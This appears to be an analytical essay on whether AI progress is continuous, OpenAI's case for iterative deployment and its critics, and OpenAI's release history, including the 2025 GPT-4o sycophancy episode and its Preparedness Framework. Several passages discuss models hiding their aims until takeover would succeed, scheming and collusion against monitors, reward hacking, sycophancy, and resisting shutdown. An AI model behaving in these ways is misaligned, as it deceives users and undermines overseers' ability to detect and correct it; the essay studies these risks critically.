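Suppose every question has a difficulty of 10 and each new model gains 2 units of ability. A model with an ability of 6 gets 2% right. Its successors, at 8, 10, 12 and 14, get 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Ability rises in equal steps, but most of the score gain comes in the two middle steps. Someone watching only this test would see years of failure, a sudden breakthrough and then a plateau. The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many actions a model needs, so this formula fits it only loosely.

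A score can also jump without a new model. The software around a model, called a harness, determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by changing two settings, as it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The models already had part of the ability, but the standard test had not shown it.

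ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "a meaningful step change" both in solving new game environments and in how efficiently it learned to do so. Astra's progress looks more modest on the broader index kept by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, where it gained 6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol and tied with a model from Anthropic at 53.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

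Researchers had argued about such jumps since 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply once the model reached 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, developers could learn little about the next model by testing today's, even if the two were close in size.

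Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of measure creates many of the jumps. A measure that accepts only a perfect answer gives no credit for getting four digits out of five right. When the researchers gave partial credit on arithmetic, the sudden rise became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under just two measures, both of which score answers as either right or wrong.

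The effect is strongest in long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of finishing. Raising its accuracy per step by four percentage points, to 99%, raises that chance to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

The same arithmetic helps explain METR's trend. With 95% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 14 steps, and with 99% accuracy, about 69. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore lets the model complete tasks about five times as long, so horizons can grow exponentially if developers keep removing the same fraction of the remaining errors. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The calculation leaves out the second cause because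 it assumes that any mistake is fatal.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument works better as advice to forecasters than as reassurance to the public. A customer who needs all 50 steps gains little from a model that usually completes 40 of them, and someone defending a network cares whether the whole attack works. For both, the jump from 8% to 61% is real. A developer can see it coming by measuring accuracy per step, but only if they know which steps matter and test them before the model can complete the whole task.

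*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved. This pattern held even with continuous scoring. An ability can therefore stay at chance level while prediction error falls smoothly, which matters for OpenAI's 2026 proposal to track progress by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. The researchers could sometimes use this to predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

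By 2026 the practical question was which abilities might jump next. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models may be far from being able to do such work, but a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was also close to zero six months before Astra.

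### Were reasoning models a paradigm shift?

Reasoning models are the best test so far of OpenAI's 2022 warning that a jump in capability or a paradigm shift could undercut its earlier alignment lessons.

Reasoning models did change how developers build AI. Besides learning from text and human feedback, as InstructGPT did, they get extensive training by trial and error, often on problems with answers a computer can check, and they use more computing power for each answer. Epoch notes that these changes came within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to tell which of them sped up progress. But developers still started from language models trained on human writing. Sutskever had expected AGI to come from AI systems that compete against each other in games, and a switch to those would have been a bigger break.

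The immediate jump in capability was also small, equal to between eight months and a little over a year of progress at the earlier pace. The change in pace had a much larger effect. The old trend, extended to September 2026, would have put the best model at about 145, roughly what OpenAI's o4-mini had scored in April 2025. Astra scored 22 points more. A safety plan that relied on the old trend would have been badly out of date within two years, although no single release was far ahead of the one before.

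Reasoning models were therefore a paradigm shift without a major discontinuity. OpenAI had named these two dangers together in 2022, and a company that watched only for a sudden leap in scores could have missed the paradigm shift.

None of these series measures alignment, so they can't show whether the old alignment lessons still applied. The ECI gives a model credit for correct answers, however it might behave when nobody is checking. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz described GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as highly intelligent but "pretty misaligned", with a tendency to pursue what an AI grader would reward over what the user wanted. He based this on early users' reports and his own impressions. A model with those traits could still fall exactly on Epoch's line.

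## Does continuous progress make it safe to learn from deployed systems?

Continuous progress makes it more likely that what a developer learns from one AI system will apply to the next. It does not show that releasing a system will reveal the most dangerous failures, that people will survive them, or that the developer will fix them in time. Those claims need separate evidence, and the evidence on timing worries even some defenders of OpenAI's approach.

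### OpenAI's argument, step by step

OpenAI made its case in a few sentences in March 2025. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI progress is continuous, so each system is only somewhat more capable than the last.
2. The next system will therefore resemble the current one, and lessons will carry over.
3. Releasing a system reveals failures that earlier tests miss.
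4. People can survive those failures and correct them.
5. The developer fixes the failures before the next system arrives.
6. Releasing systems therefore makes AI safer.

Continuous progress makes it safe to learn from deployed systems only if failures are survivable, fixes come in time, and release does not create more danger than it removes, for example by helping competitors move faster. OpenAI did not explicitly claim that either of the first two conditions would hold, and it acknowledged that some failures could end in "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

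Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, has personally defended much of this argument. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he replied to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Barak agreed that AI would not be safe by default. But he thought they distinguished too sharply between current AI and superintelligence, because he expected a long series of systems in between. If progress is continuous, he wrote, "we have more than one chance to get it right".

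### Will the next system resemble this one?

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak assumed that AGI would largely be a scaled-up version of current models. If so, researchers could develop safety methods on today's models and see which keep working as models grow. The same assumption made him doubt any method that shows no sign of working now.

Barak does not expect a distinct "AGI moment". AI is already better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it will pass the human level in different skills at different times. He thinks people may recognize AGI only in retrospect, much as they do with recessions.

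Smooth progress can still make old precautions useless. Mowshowitz uses the term "phase change" for the point when a new model opens up uses that existing safeguards do not fit. He thinks several may already have happened, including the arrival of GPT-4 and o1, though neither model was a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. He thinks it would be a very big change if AI no longer needed a person in the loop. Suppose an AI can do nine of the ten steps in approving a bank loan, and an employee does the tenth and notices when something has gone wrong in the other nine. The next model is only slightly better, but it can also do the tenth step, so the bank removes the employee and no one is left to notice mistakes.

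A new way of building AI could also make old lessons less useful. Barak conceded that superintelligence might require completely different methods, but he argued that in that case it would be further away and current models would be less risky. A commenter on *A non-review* pointed out that scaling and new methods might both lead to superintelligence, and that a breakthrough could come at any time. Barak thought this position was somewhat "anti-empirical", because no evidence from current models could count against it. But reasoning models support the commenter's view, because they built on existing language models and still put earlier lessons in doubt.

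Continuous progress in test scores is therefore good evidence that the next model will have similar abilities, but weaker evidence that people will use it in similar ways or that it will behave similarly when it has more power.

### What release reveals

Developers can test only for dangers they have thought of, while millions of users will try things that nobody at the company imagined. This is the best reason to expect developers to learn something new from releasing a system, and it would hold even if progress came in jumps.

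Barak adds that developers can monitor for dangerous use as well as train models to refuse it. A person needs to get past refusals only once but must avoid detection on every query. If monitoring catches 10% of dangerous queries, and each query has the same independent chance of detection, a person who needs 20 answers has a 12% chance of going unnoticed (0.9²⁰). Monitoring can also reveal new kinds of misuse before they cause large-scale harm.

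Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". A developer can reduce this exposure by releasing a model only to trusted users. But trusted users are also less likely to misuse the model in surprising ways, so the developer learns less about misuse.

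### Could a dangerous model wait?

Releasing an AI system reveals only the failures that occur. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a system that behaves well until misbehaving would succeed. They distinguish the period before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals from the period after, when it must never try because it would succeed. Researchers can test only systems from the earlier period, but their methods have to work in the later one. As a reply to Barak put it, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

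The book's online supplement compares this to making a co-worker named Bob the dictator of a country. The townspeople could first make him mock dictator of the town and see whether he abuses his power. But they would be watching him and could still remove him, so they would learn little from his good behavior about what he would do with an army.

Barak replied that there would be many generations of Bobs. The first would do the work of an intern, later ones would manage teams, and one might become the real mayor of a town before any Bob ran a country. The last Bob could come as a surprise only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in other work, which Barak found very unlikely. He expected that a tendency to act covertly would change gradually between models, so researchers could observe it well before superintelligence.

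Another commenter described how this could go wrong if every model above 50 on some scale of ability could reliably hide its aims, and takeover became possible at 90. Researchers could study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, only in models below 50, but their methods would have to work all the way to 90. The models they caught might also differ from the ones they missed, because the caught models were bad at hiding. Models would also have less reason to act early if they were content for a later model to take over. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion were among the hardest problems to study. He still thought researchers could learn from current models, even if they learned that the problem was getting worse and they had no good solution.

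Gradual changes in ability can also cause an abrupt change in behavior. In one commenter's example, an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once it thinks the chance is 23%. It seems harmless for 22 days and acts on the next. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. The company would get its warning, but at an 18% risk of losing control. Barak objected that this treats AI as a single entity. He thought that if there were many copies from several companies, some might be caught.

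His answer is strongest if failed attempts are common. A commenter who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, agreed that progress would be fairly continuous but thought it would be too fast for failed attempts to be common. He did not expect any AI system to take over its company's data center and get caught before another system succeeded permanently. He also said that alignment tests catch only some kinds of misbehavior, so models could do better on the tests while the kinds they miss got worse. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming expected observed misbehavior to fall to zero by default as models got better at recognizing tests, and thought this would look like progress.

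Some evidence supports Barak's side. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he wrote that AI had arguably passed the level at which people could supervise it reliably, yet its alignment was still improving. He said developers could use models to monitor other models because they had not seen very significant scheming or collusion. He called this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far. If it holds, it partly answers the worry that safety methods must fail once people can no longer check a model's work. But it depends on what researchers observed in those models and does not follow from continuous progress. Barak warned that if models became schemers, researchers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

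### Would people survive the failures?

Barak expects a path to catastrophe to include many smaller disasters, with the harm growing roughly exponentially. He does not claim that people would respond well to these disasters. If AI development ends badly, he thinks it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all". So even if progress is continuous, people might be warned and still fail to prevent the catastrophe.

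One reply compared the situation to a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. Aligning one superintelligence would not help much if developers failed with its successor a year later. If each new system has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through ten systems is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the first system has a 5% risk but developers learn enough from each one to halve the risk of the next, the chance rises to about 90%. Capabilities could grow at the same steady rate in both cases, so steady growth does not show whether the risk is falling.

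OpenAI also plans to use several safeguards at once, so that all of them would have to fail before someone gets hurt. Mowshowitz supports this but thinks the safeguards are likely to fail together when the stakes are highest, because an AI that can get around one can probably get around the others. Suppose a model's safety training fails and four other safeguards each miss 10% of its dangerous actions. One dangerous action in 10,000 gets through if the safeguards fail independently, but one in ten does if they all miss the same actions. Mowshowitz thinks a developer in such a crisis should count on at most one effective second chance, not four.

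Whether a failure is survivable also depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or turn it off, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Mowshowitz therefore thinks developers can responsibly be much more aggressive with closed releases than with open ones. But a closed release gives the developer this control only as long as the model cannot escape it.

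### Can repairs keep up?

MIRI's response argues that OpenAI may be using "continuous" to mean "slow and gradual". OpenAI predicted that the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. MIRI's response describes this as centuries of change compressed into a few years and objects that predicting an upheaval does not make it safe. This description slightly overstates OpenAI's claim, which was only that AGI's transformative impact would *start* within a few years. But OpenAI did not say how long the change would take, and its duration determines how much a developer can learn along the way.

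Suppose again that one round of release, observation and repair takes six months. A capability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(6/*d*) during that time:

| Capability doubles every | Growth in one six-month cycle | Growth in four cycles (two years) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |

Progress is continuous in both rows, which roughly match METR's long-run and more recent trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the developer starts by studying a model that can do two-hour tasks, the newest model at the end of the cycle can do tasks of about 3.6 hours at the slower pace, or 5.7 hours at the faster one. To keep growth to 1.8 times per cycle at the faster pace, the developer would have to finish each cycle in less than three and a half months. Otherwise it has to apply its lessons to a less familiar system,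 though a model that can do tasks 2.8 times as long is not necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous.

Trager told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another. More frequent releases would make each step smaller but leave less time to learn from it. If the developer above released a model every month, six newer models would come out before the repairs for one were ready. Those repairs might still work, but the developer would find out only after releasing the newer models.

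Other technologies took much longer to become safe than AI may have. Barak notes that commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per distance traveled by a factor of about 100. He thinks AI may advance in a decade by the equivalent of going from bicycles to spaceships. AI also has no single measure of success like a safe landing.

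People may also be slow to fix a flaw after finding it. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking whether someone has altered data, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An AI company can update its own models faster than that, but it cannot update the systems of every hospital, bank and government that depends on them.

OpenAI's supporters hope that people will adapt as they gain experience with AI. Barak argues that people will also have better AI to help them defend against attacks and do safety research. But the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

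By March 2026 Barak was pessimistic about institutions too. He wrote that society was not ready for AI and showed no signs of getting ready, whether for cyberattacks, economic disruption or threats to democracy. Gradual release had given governments time to prepare, but he thought they had not used it well. He doubted they would use a pause well either, so he did not see stopping AI development as the solution.

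Barak thinks alignment is improving, but not enough to match the higher stakes of more capable models. Leike had hoped automated researchers would close the gap, but Barak doesn't expect them to. Continuous progress helps researchers learn from earlier systems, but Barak argues that it would also leave no pause for solving alignment between building automated researchers and deploying powerful AI widely. By the time AI is truly superhuman at safety research, he argues, it will already have many uses that could cause great harm.

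A developer can still gain time by waiting until its fixes work, though its competitors might not wait. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". If it followed this rule, it would fix known problems before moving on, even if capability were growing quickly.

### Does waiting cause a bigger jump later?

A LessWrong post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, reconstructs OpenAI's argument for moving quickly. Its two authors did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the argument, but they found it stronger than they had expected. They agreed that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safest. But they thought a slow takeoff might be more likely if AGI came soon, because coordination would be easier and there would be less unused computing power, as Altman had argued in 2023.

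Unused computing power matters because a developer can later use it all on one model. If the amount available for training doubles every year, a developer that trains a new model each year can double the computing power with each model. If it has to stop training for three years, its next model can use eight times as much computing power as its last. The pause might cause the kind of jump that makes earlier safety lessons less useful.

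The post also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers would have powerful systems to study and governments would be responding to problems they could see. It might therefore be worth reaching AGI sooner if that made takeoff longer.

However, developers cannot simply choose that exchange, because they can speed up their work today but the length of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. If researchers discover a much more efficient training method just before AGI, hurrying earlier will have reduced the time to prepare without slowing takeoff. A pause that limits chip production as well as training also need not leave much computing power unused.

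Even if the argument is right, it supports training models promptly rather than releasing them. A company could use all its chips, improve its models in small steps and show each one only to a few testers. The case for wider release depends on what competitors do. If one company holds back a model, another may release something similar later, and the public may face a larger step. Barak also worries about a world with no competition, in which a company uses powerful AI only internally, without showing it to the public.

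Releasing a model can speed up those competitors, though. Mowshowitz notes that they can train their own models on its outputs or try to work out how the developer built it. If one company releases every model as soon as it is ready, others may do the same. He thinks even small differences in timing can matter, and gives the example of r1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In his view, its release date relative to other models had a surprisingly large effect.

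These effects could cancel out the safety benefits. Suppose releasing a model saves a developer one month of safety research but brings the next generation of AI forward by two months. Despite what it learned, the developer would be a month further behind in its safety research when that generation arrived. OpenAI's 2025 page did not estimate either effect, so readers could not tell which one OpenAI expected to be larger.

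### Who has to show that it is safe?

OpenAI called its willingness to learn from deployment "embracing uncertainty". MIRI argues in its response that uncertainty about extinction is a reason to wait. It compares OpenAI's language to a 1954 advertisement in which tobacco companies questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer, and a 1997 advertisement in which Mobil said science would soon provide better answers about global warming. The comparison is imperfect, because tobacco companies were disputing evidence about a product people already used, while the worst dangers of AI come from systems that nobody has built. MIRI's stronger point is that scientists can test a theory in many ways, so they do not have to run an unrepeatable experiment that they think is likely to kill everyone.

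The response also accuses OpenAI of reversing the burden of proof. OpenAI hopes to use increasingly intelligent AI to align superintelligence, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this will work. An AI that can solve alignment might already be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of capability are. The response therefore argues that a company building something it thinks could cause extinction must show that it will not. This is an objection to building superintelligence at all, so keeping a dangerous model private would not answer it.

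Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with suitable precautions. But he thinks companies release models mainly because it is good business, and that business and safety considerations both favor release at the moment only by coincidence. If safety no longer favors release, the company will need a reason to give up revenue. He therefore supports iterative deployment only if a company also uses it to learn when to stop.

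Barak asked his critics what evidence from current AI would change their expectations. One critic wanted developers to nearly eliminate failures on tasks that models can already do before building more capable models. Models would almost never delete whole codebases, lie in their written reasoning or answer questions they should refuse. Developers could try to meet this standard now, but a model that had learned to hide its failures could also meet it.

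## How did OpenAI test and release models from 2020 to mid-2026?

OpenAI's March 2025 statement described its existing practice. For almost five years, the company had given new models to small groups first and learned from how people used them. OpenAI made a larger change a month later, when it rewrote its rules for dangerous capabilities. It dropped the requirement for new tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. It also defined, for the first time, how fast AI progress would have to become before the company stopped development.

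### The GPT-3 API

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API). People could download GPT-2, but GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's computers, where customers' software sent it text and got text back. OpenAI (2020) said that selling access would help pay for research, that most organizations could not afford to run such large models themselves, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Because OpenAI could not predict everything people would do with the models, it thought widening access over time was safer than releasing a model it could not take back.

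OpenAI expanded the API by letting in more and more users, whereas it had released GPT-2 by publishing larger and larger versions. The API started in a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how open-ended it was and what the developer would do about misuse. They worried most about applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch, although AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) noted that access was still limited to certain countries.

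The API also made misuse much easier for OpenAI to detect. In 2019, researchers had looked for misuse of GPT-2 by reading internet forums, but with the API, OpenAI could monitor how people used its models. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by Brundage, Leike and others, reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and for malware written with Codex, its programming model. It also found people advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, two uses that had been less prominent in its risk assessments.

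OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can draw attention to misleading content that already exists.

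OpenAI applied some of these lessons to later models. It built classifiers, programs that detect content such as hate speech or harassment, and used them to filter new models' training data. It had done less of this for GPT-3, which it at first regarded as an internal research project and not a product, but it could have corrected that mistake without releasing anything.

OpenAI's experience with the API is good evidence that releasing a model can reveal unexpected misuse, but weaker evidence of how much misuse the company missed. OpenAI could count only the people it caught, and at the end of the post it asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect. It also warned that safety and profit would not always go together, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align.

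### ChatGPT and the testing of GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman said in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* (2023) that it was free in most of the world. People could ask it to write almost anything, so it was close to the open-ended applications that had worried OpenAI's reviewers in 2020.

By then the company already had a more advanced model, GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI spent about seven months evaluating it, attacking it to find weaknesses and improving its safeguards before releasing it in March 2023. ARC Evals, now called METR, also tested the model before release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

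Long testing makes it harder for OpenAI to let the public experience AI in small steps, as it wants to. When people first tried ChatGPT, OpenAI had already had GPT-4 for about three months, and the public waited four more months to see it. Releasing GPT-4 sooner would have given the public a more up-to-date picture of AI but a less thoroughly tested model.

This trade-off becomes harder as releases become more frequent. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever, because reasoning methods could add new abilities with less training. A company that finishes a model every two months and tests each one for seven months will usually have three or four models in testing, all newer than anything the public has used. OpenAI responded by automating more of its tests and having experts periodically check that the tests measured the right things.

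Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had recently released models after very short testing periods. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model.

### A failed update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published a detailed account of what it had learned from the release, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

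The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to score the model's answers in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

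A simple example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 |
| 65% | 35% | 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 |

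Training still favors the frank answer after one shift of 15 percentage points, but favors flattery after a second shift of the same size. A small, steady change in how OpenAI trains the model can therefore alter its behavior sharply without any jump in capability.

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before the launch:

| Check | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Results generally looked good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
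| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | The tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers despite its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

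The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own computers.

At ChatGPT's scale, a bad update can harm many people in a few days. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported 500 million weekly users. If the update reached half of them and gave one in 10,000 of those seriously harmful encouragement, it would have harmed 25,000 people.

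Afterward, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It had said little about this update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in the future. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

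The episode supports OpenAI's claim that release reveals failures that tests miss, but some of its own testers had already noticed that something seemed wrong. The trial with a few users was itself a small release, and it gave misleading results because people often like being flattered, so a developer can learn from deployment only if it measures the right thing. Users could also see this failure in their own conversations, which would not have been true of a model hiding its aims.

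Less obvious sycophancy took longer to fix after release. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites a Rolling Stone report about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. This had been happening for some time before the GPT-4o update made it much worse, so restoring the previous version could reverse that increase but not fix the older problem.

### The rules for a jump in capability

OpenAI's main safeguard against a dangerous leap in capability was its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. The Federation of American Scientists found its structure similar to ARC Evals' outline for a responsible scaling policy, which requires developers to have stronger safeguards in place as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI released the second version, *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025, nine days before the failed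 GPT-4o update.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles or there is a major algorithmic breakthrough | Before each release that might cross a new threshold; during development if forecasts justify it |
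| Condition for release | Risk with safeguards in place is medium or lower | A High model has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Risk with safeguards in place is high or lower | Safeguards for a Critical model; until OpenAI has specified them, development stops |
| Emergency practice | Safety drills at least once a year | Less emphasis on drills, more on continuous attempts to break the safeguards |

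Effective compute usually means the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A 100-fold increase from one model to the next includes six full doublings, so the 2023 rule would require at least six rounds of tests. The rule limits how much effective compute OpenAI can add between tests. A model's abilities could still jump within one doubling, but with the rule OpenAI is more likely to find the gain before training ends.

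The doubling rule would have been less useful for reasoning models, which improved mainly because OpenAI changed how it trained them. The rule's other part, about major algorithmic breakthroughs, would have applied to them as long as OpenAI recognized the breakthrough in time.

The 2025 framework has no doubling rule. It covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, including powerful AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI picks a suitable point to test it. The company's list of 12 key changes omits the removal of the doubling rule, and Mowshowitz warned readers that the list was incomplete.

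The new approach suits continuous progress, because forecasts work best when capability follows its earlier trend and are most likely to miss a model that breaks it. Mowshowitz had raised a similar concern about the first version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, where he wrote that its biggest danger was failing to anticipate what was coming "where something discontinuous happens". A fixed schedule based on computing power depends less on predictions.

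OpenAI also narrowed the range of dangers it prepared for. In 2023 it had a category for "unknown unknowns" and a process for finding them. In 2025 it tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. These criteria excluded dangers that nobody had yet identified, because such dangers can't be measured. OpenAI said it would review its categories periodically, so it could add these dangers only once they were identified.

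In its updated framework, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, and models that copy themselves and resist being shut down, into a set of subjects for further research. Goldman and Kahn quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad it had updated the framework.

Persuasion disappeared from both lists. OpenAI preferred to address it through its rules on political use and by monitoring customers. One safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because such risks are hard to test before release. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that an extremely persuasive AI could talk people out of stopping it, so harm that looked repairable might not be.

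The GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered either version's strictest rules. In 2025, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It handled most less severe failures through its ordinary launch checks.

### High and Critical

In the 2025 framework, a High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of danger. For example, a model with a High capability might help someone with basic scientific training create a known biological threat. A model with a Critical capability might help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous biological threat.

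In 2023, OpenAI ruled out releasing models above medium risk, but this limit applied to the risk that remained after it had added safeguards. A model that was high-risk without safeguards could still qualify for release if they reduced the risk to medium. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing High-risk models, which it had earlier refused to do. Mowshowitz saw no practical change because the 2023 limit already allowed this with safeguards, though he doubted the safeguards would work well enough.

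OpenAI gave examples of evidence that a model was safe enough. If the risk is malicious users, the evidence might show that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitors catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the risk is a misaligned model, the evidence might show that the model cannot act on its own, that it follows human values or instructions, that overseers will stop harmful actions, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm. Some of these arguments depend on how well developers understand the model, while others could hold even if developers misunderstand it, as long as the limits on its access are secure.

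OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity could be used widely inside the company, even if customers never received the model. It explained that a model able to get around the company's security and monitoring could weaken OpenAI's ability to control every other risk.

OpenAI also acknowledged that while past deployments were an important source of information about existing risks, new risks might require significant safeguards against harms that had never happened. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do about these risks. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

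### How fast is too fast?

OpenAI's March 2025 page did not mention takeoff speed, but its 2023 framework had already included the danger of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI warned there that "a concentrated burst of capability gains" could outstrip its ability to anticipate and react. It treated a model as critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own, such as finding and confirming a way to train AI with half as much computing power.

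The 2025 framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It is a superhuman research scientist.
- It helps produce a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months.

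OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from o1 to o3. Under the second condition, a step that took about 20 weeks in 2024 would take four weeks. In three months at that pace, OpenAI would produce about three generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

This threshold measures the pace of progress rather than the size of any single leap, so continuous progress could meet it. At four times the 2024 pace, a company would make four years of progress in one year without meeting the second condition. METR later measured a much smaller speedup, 1.9-fold, at Anthropic.

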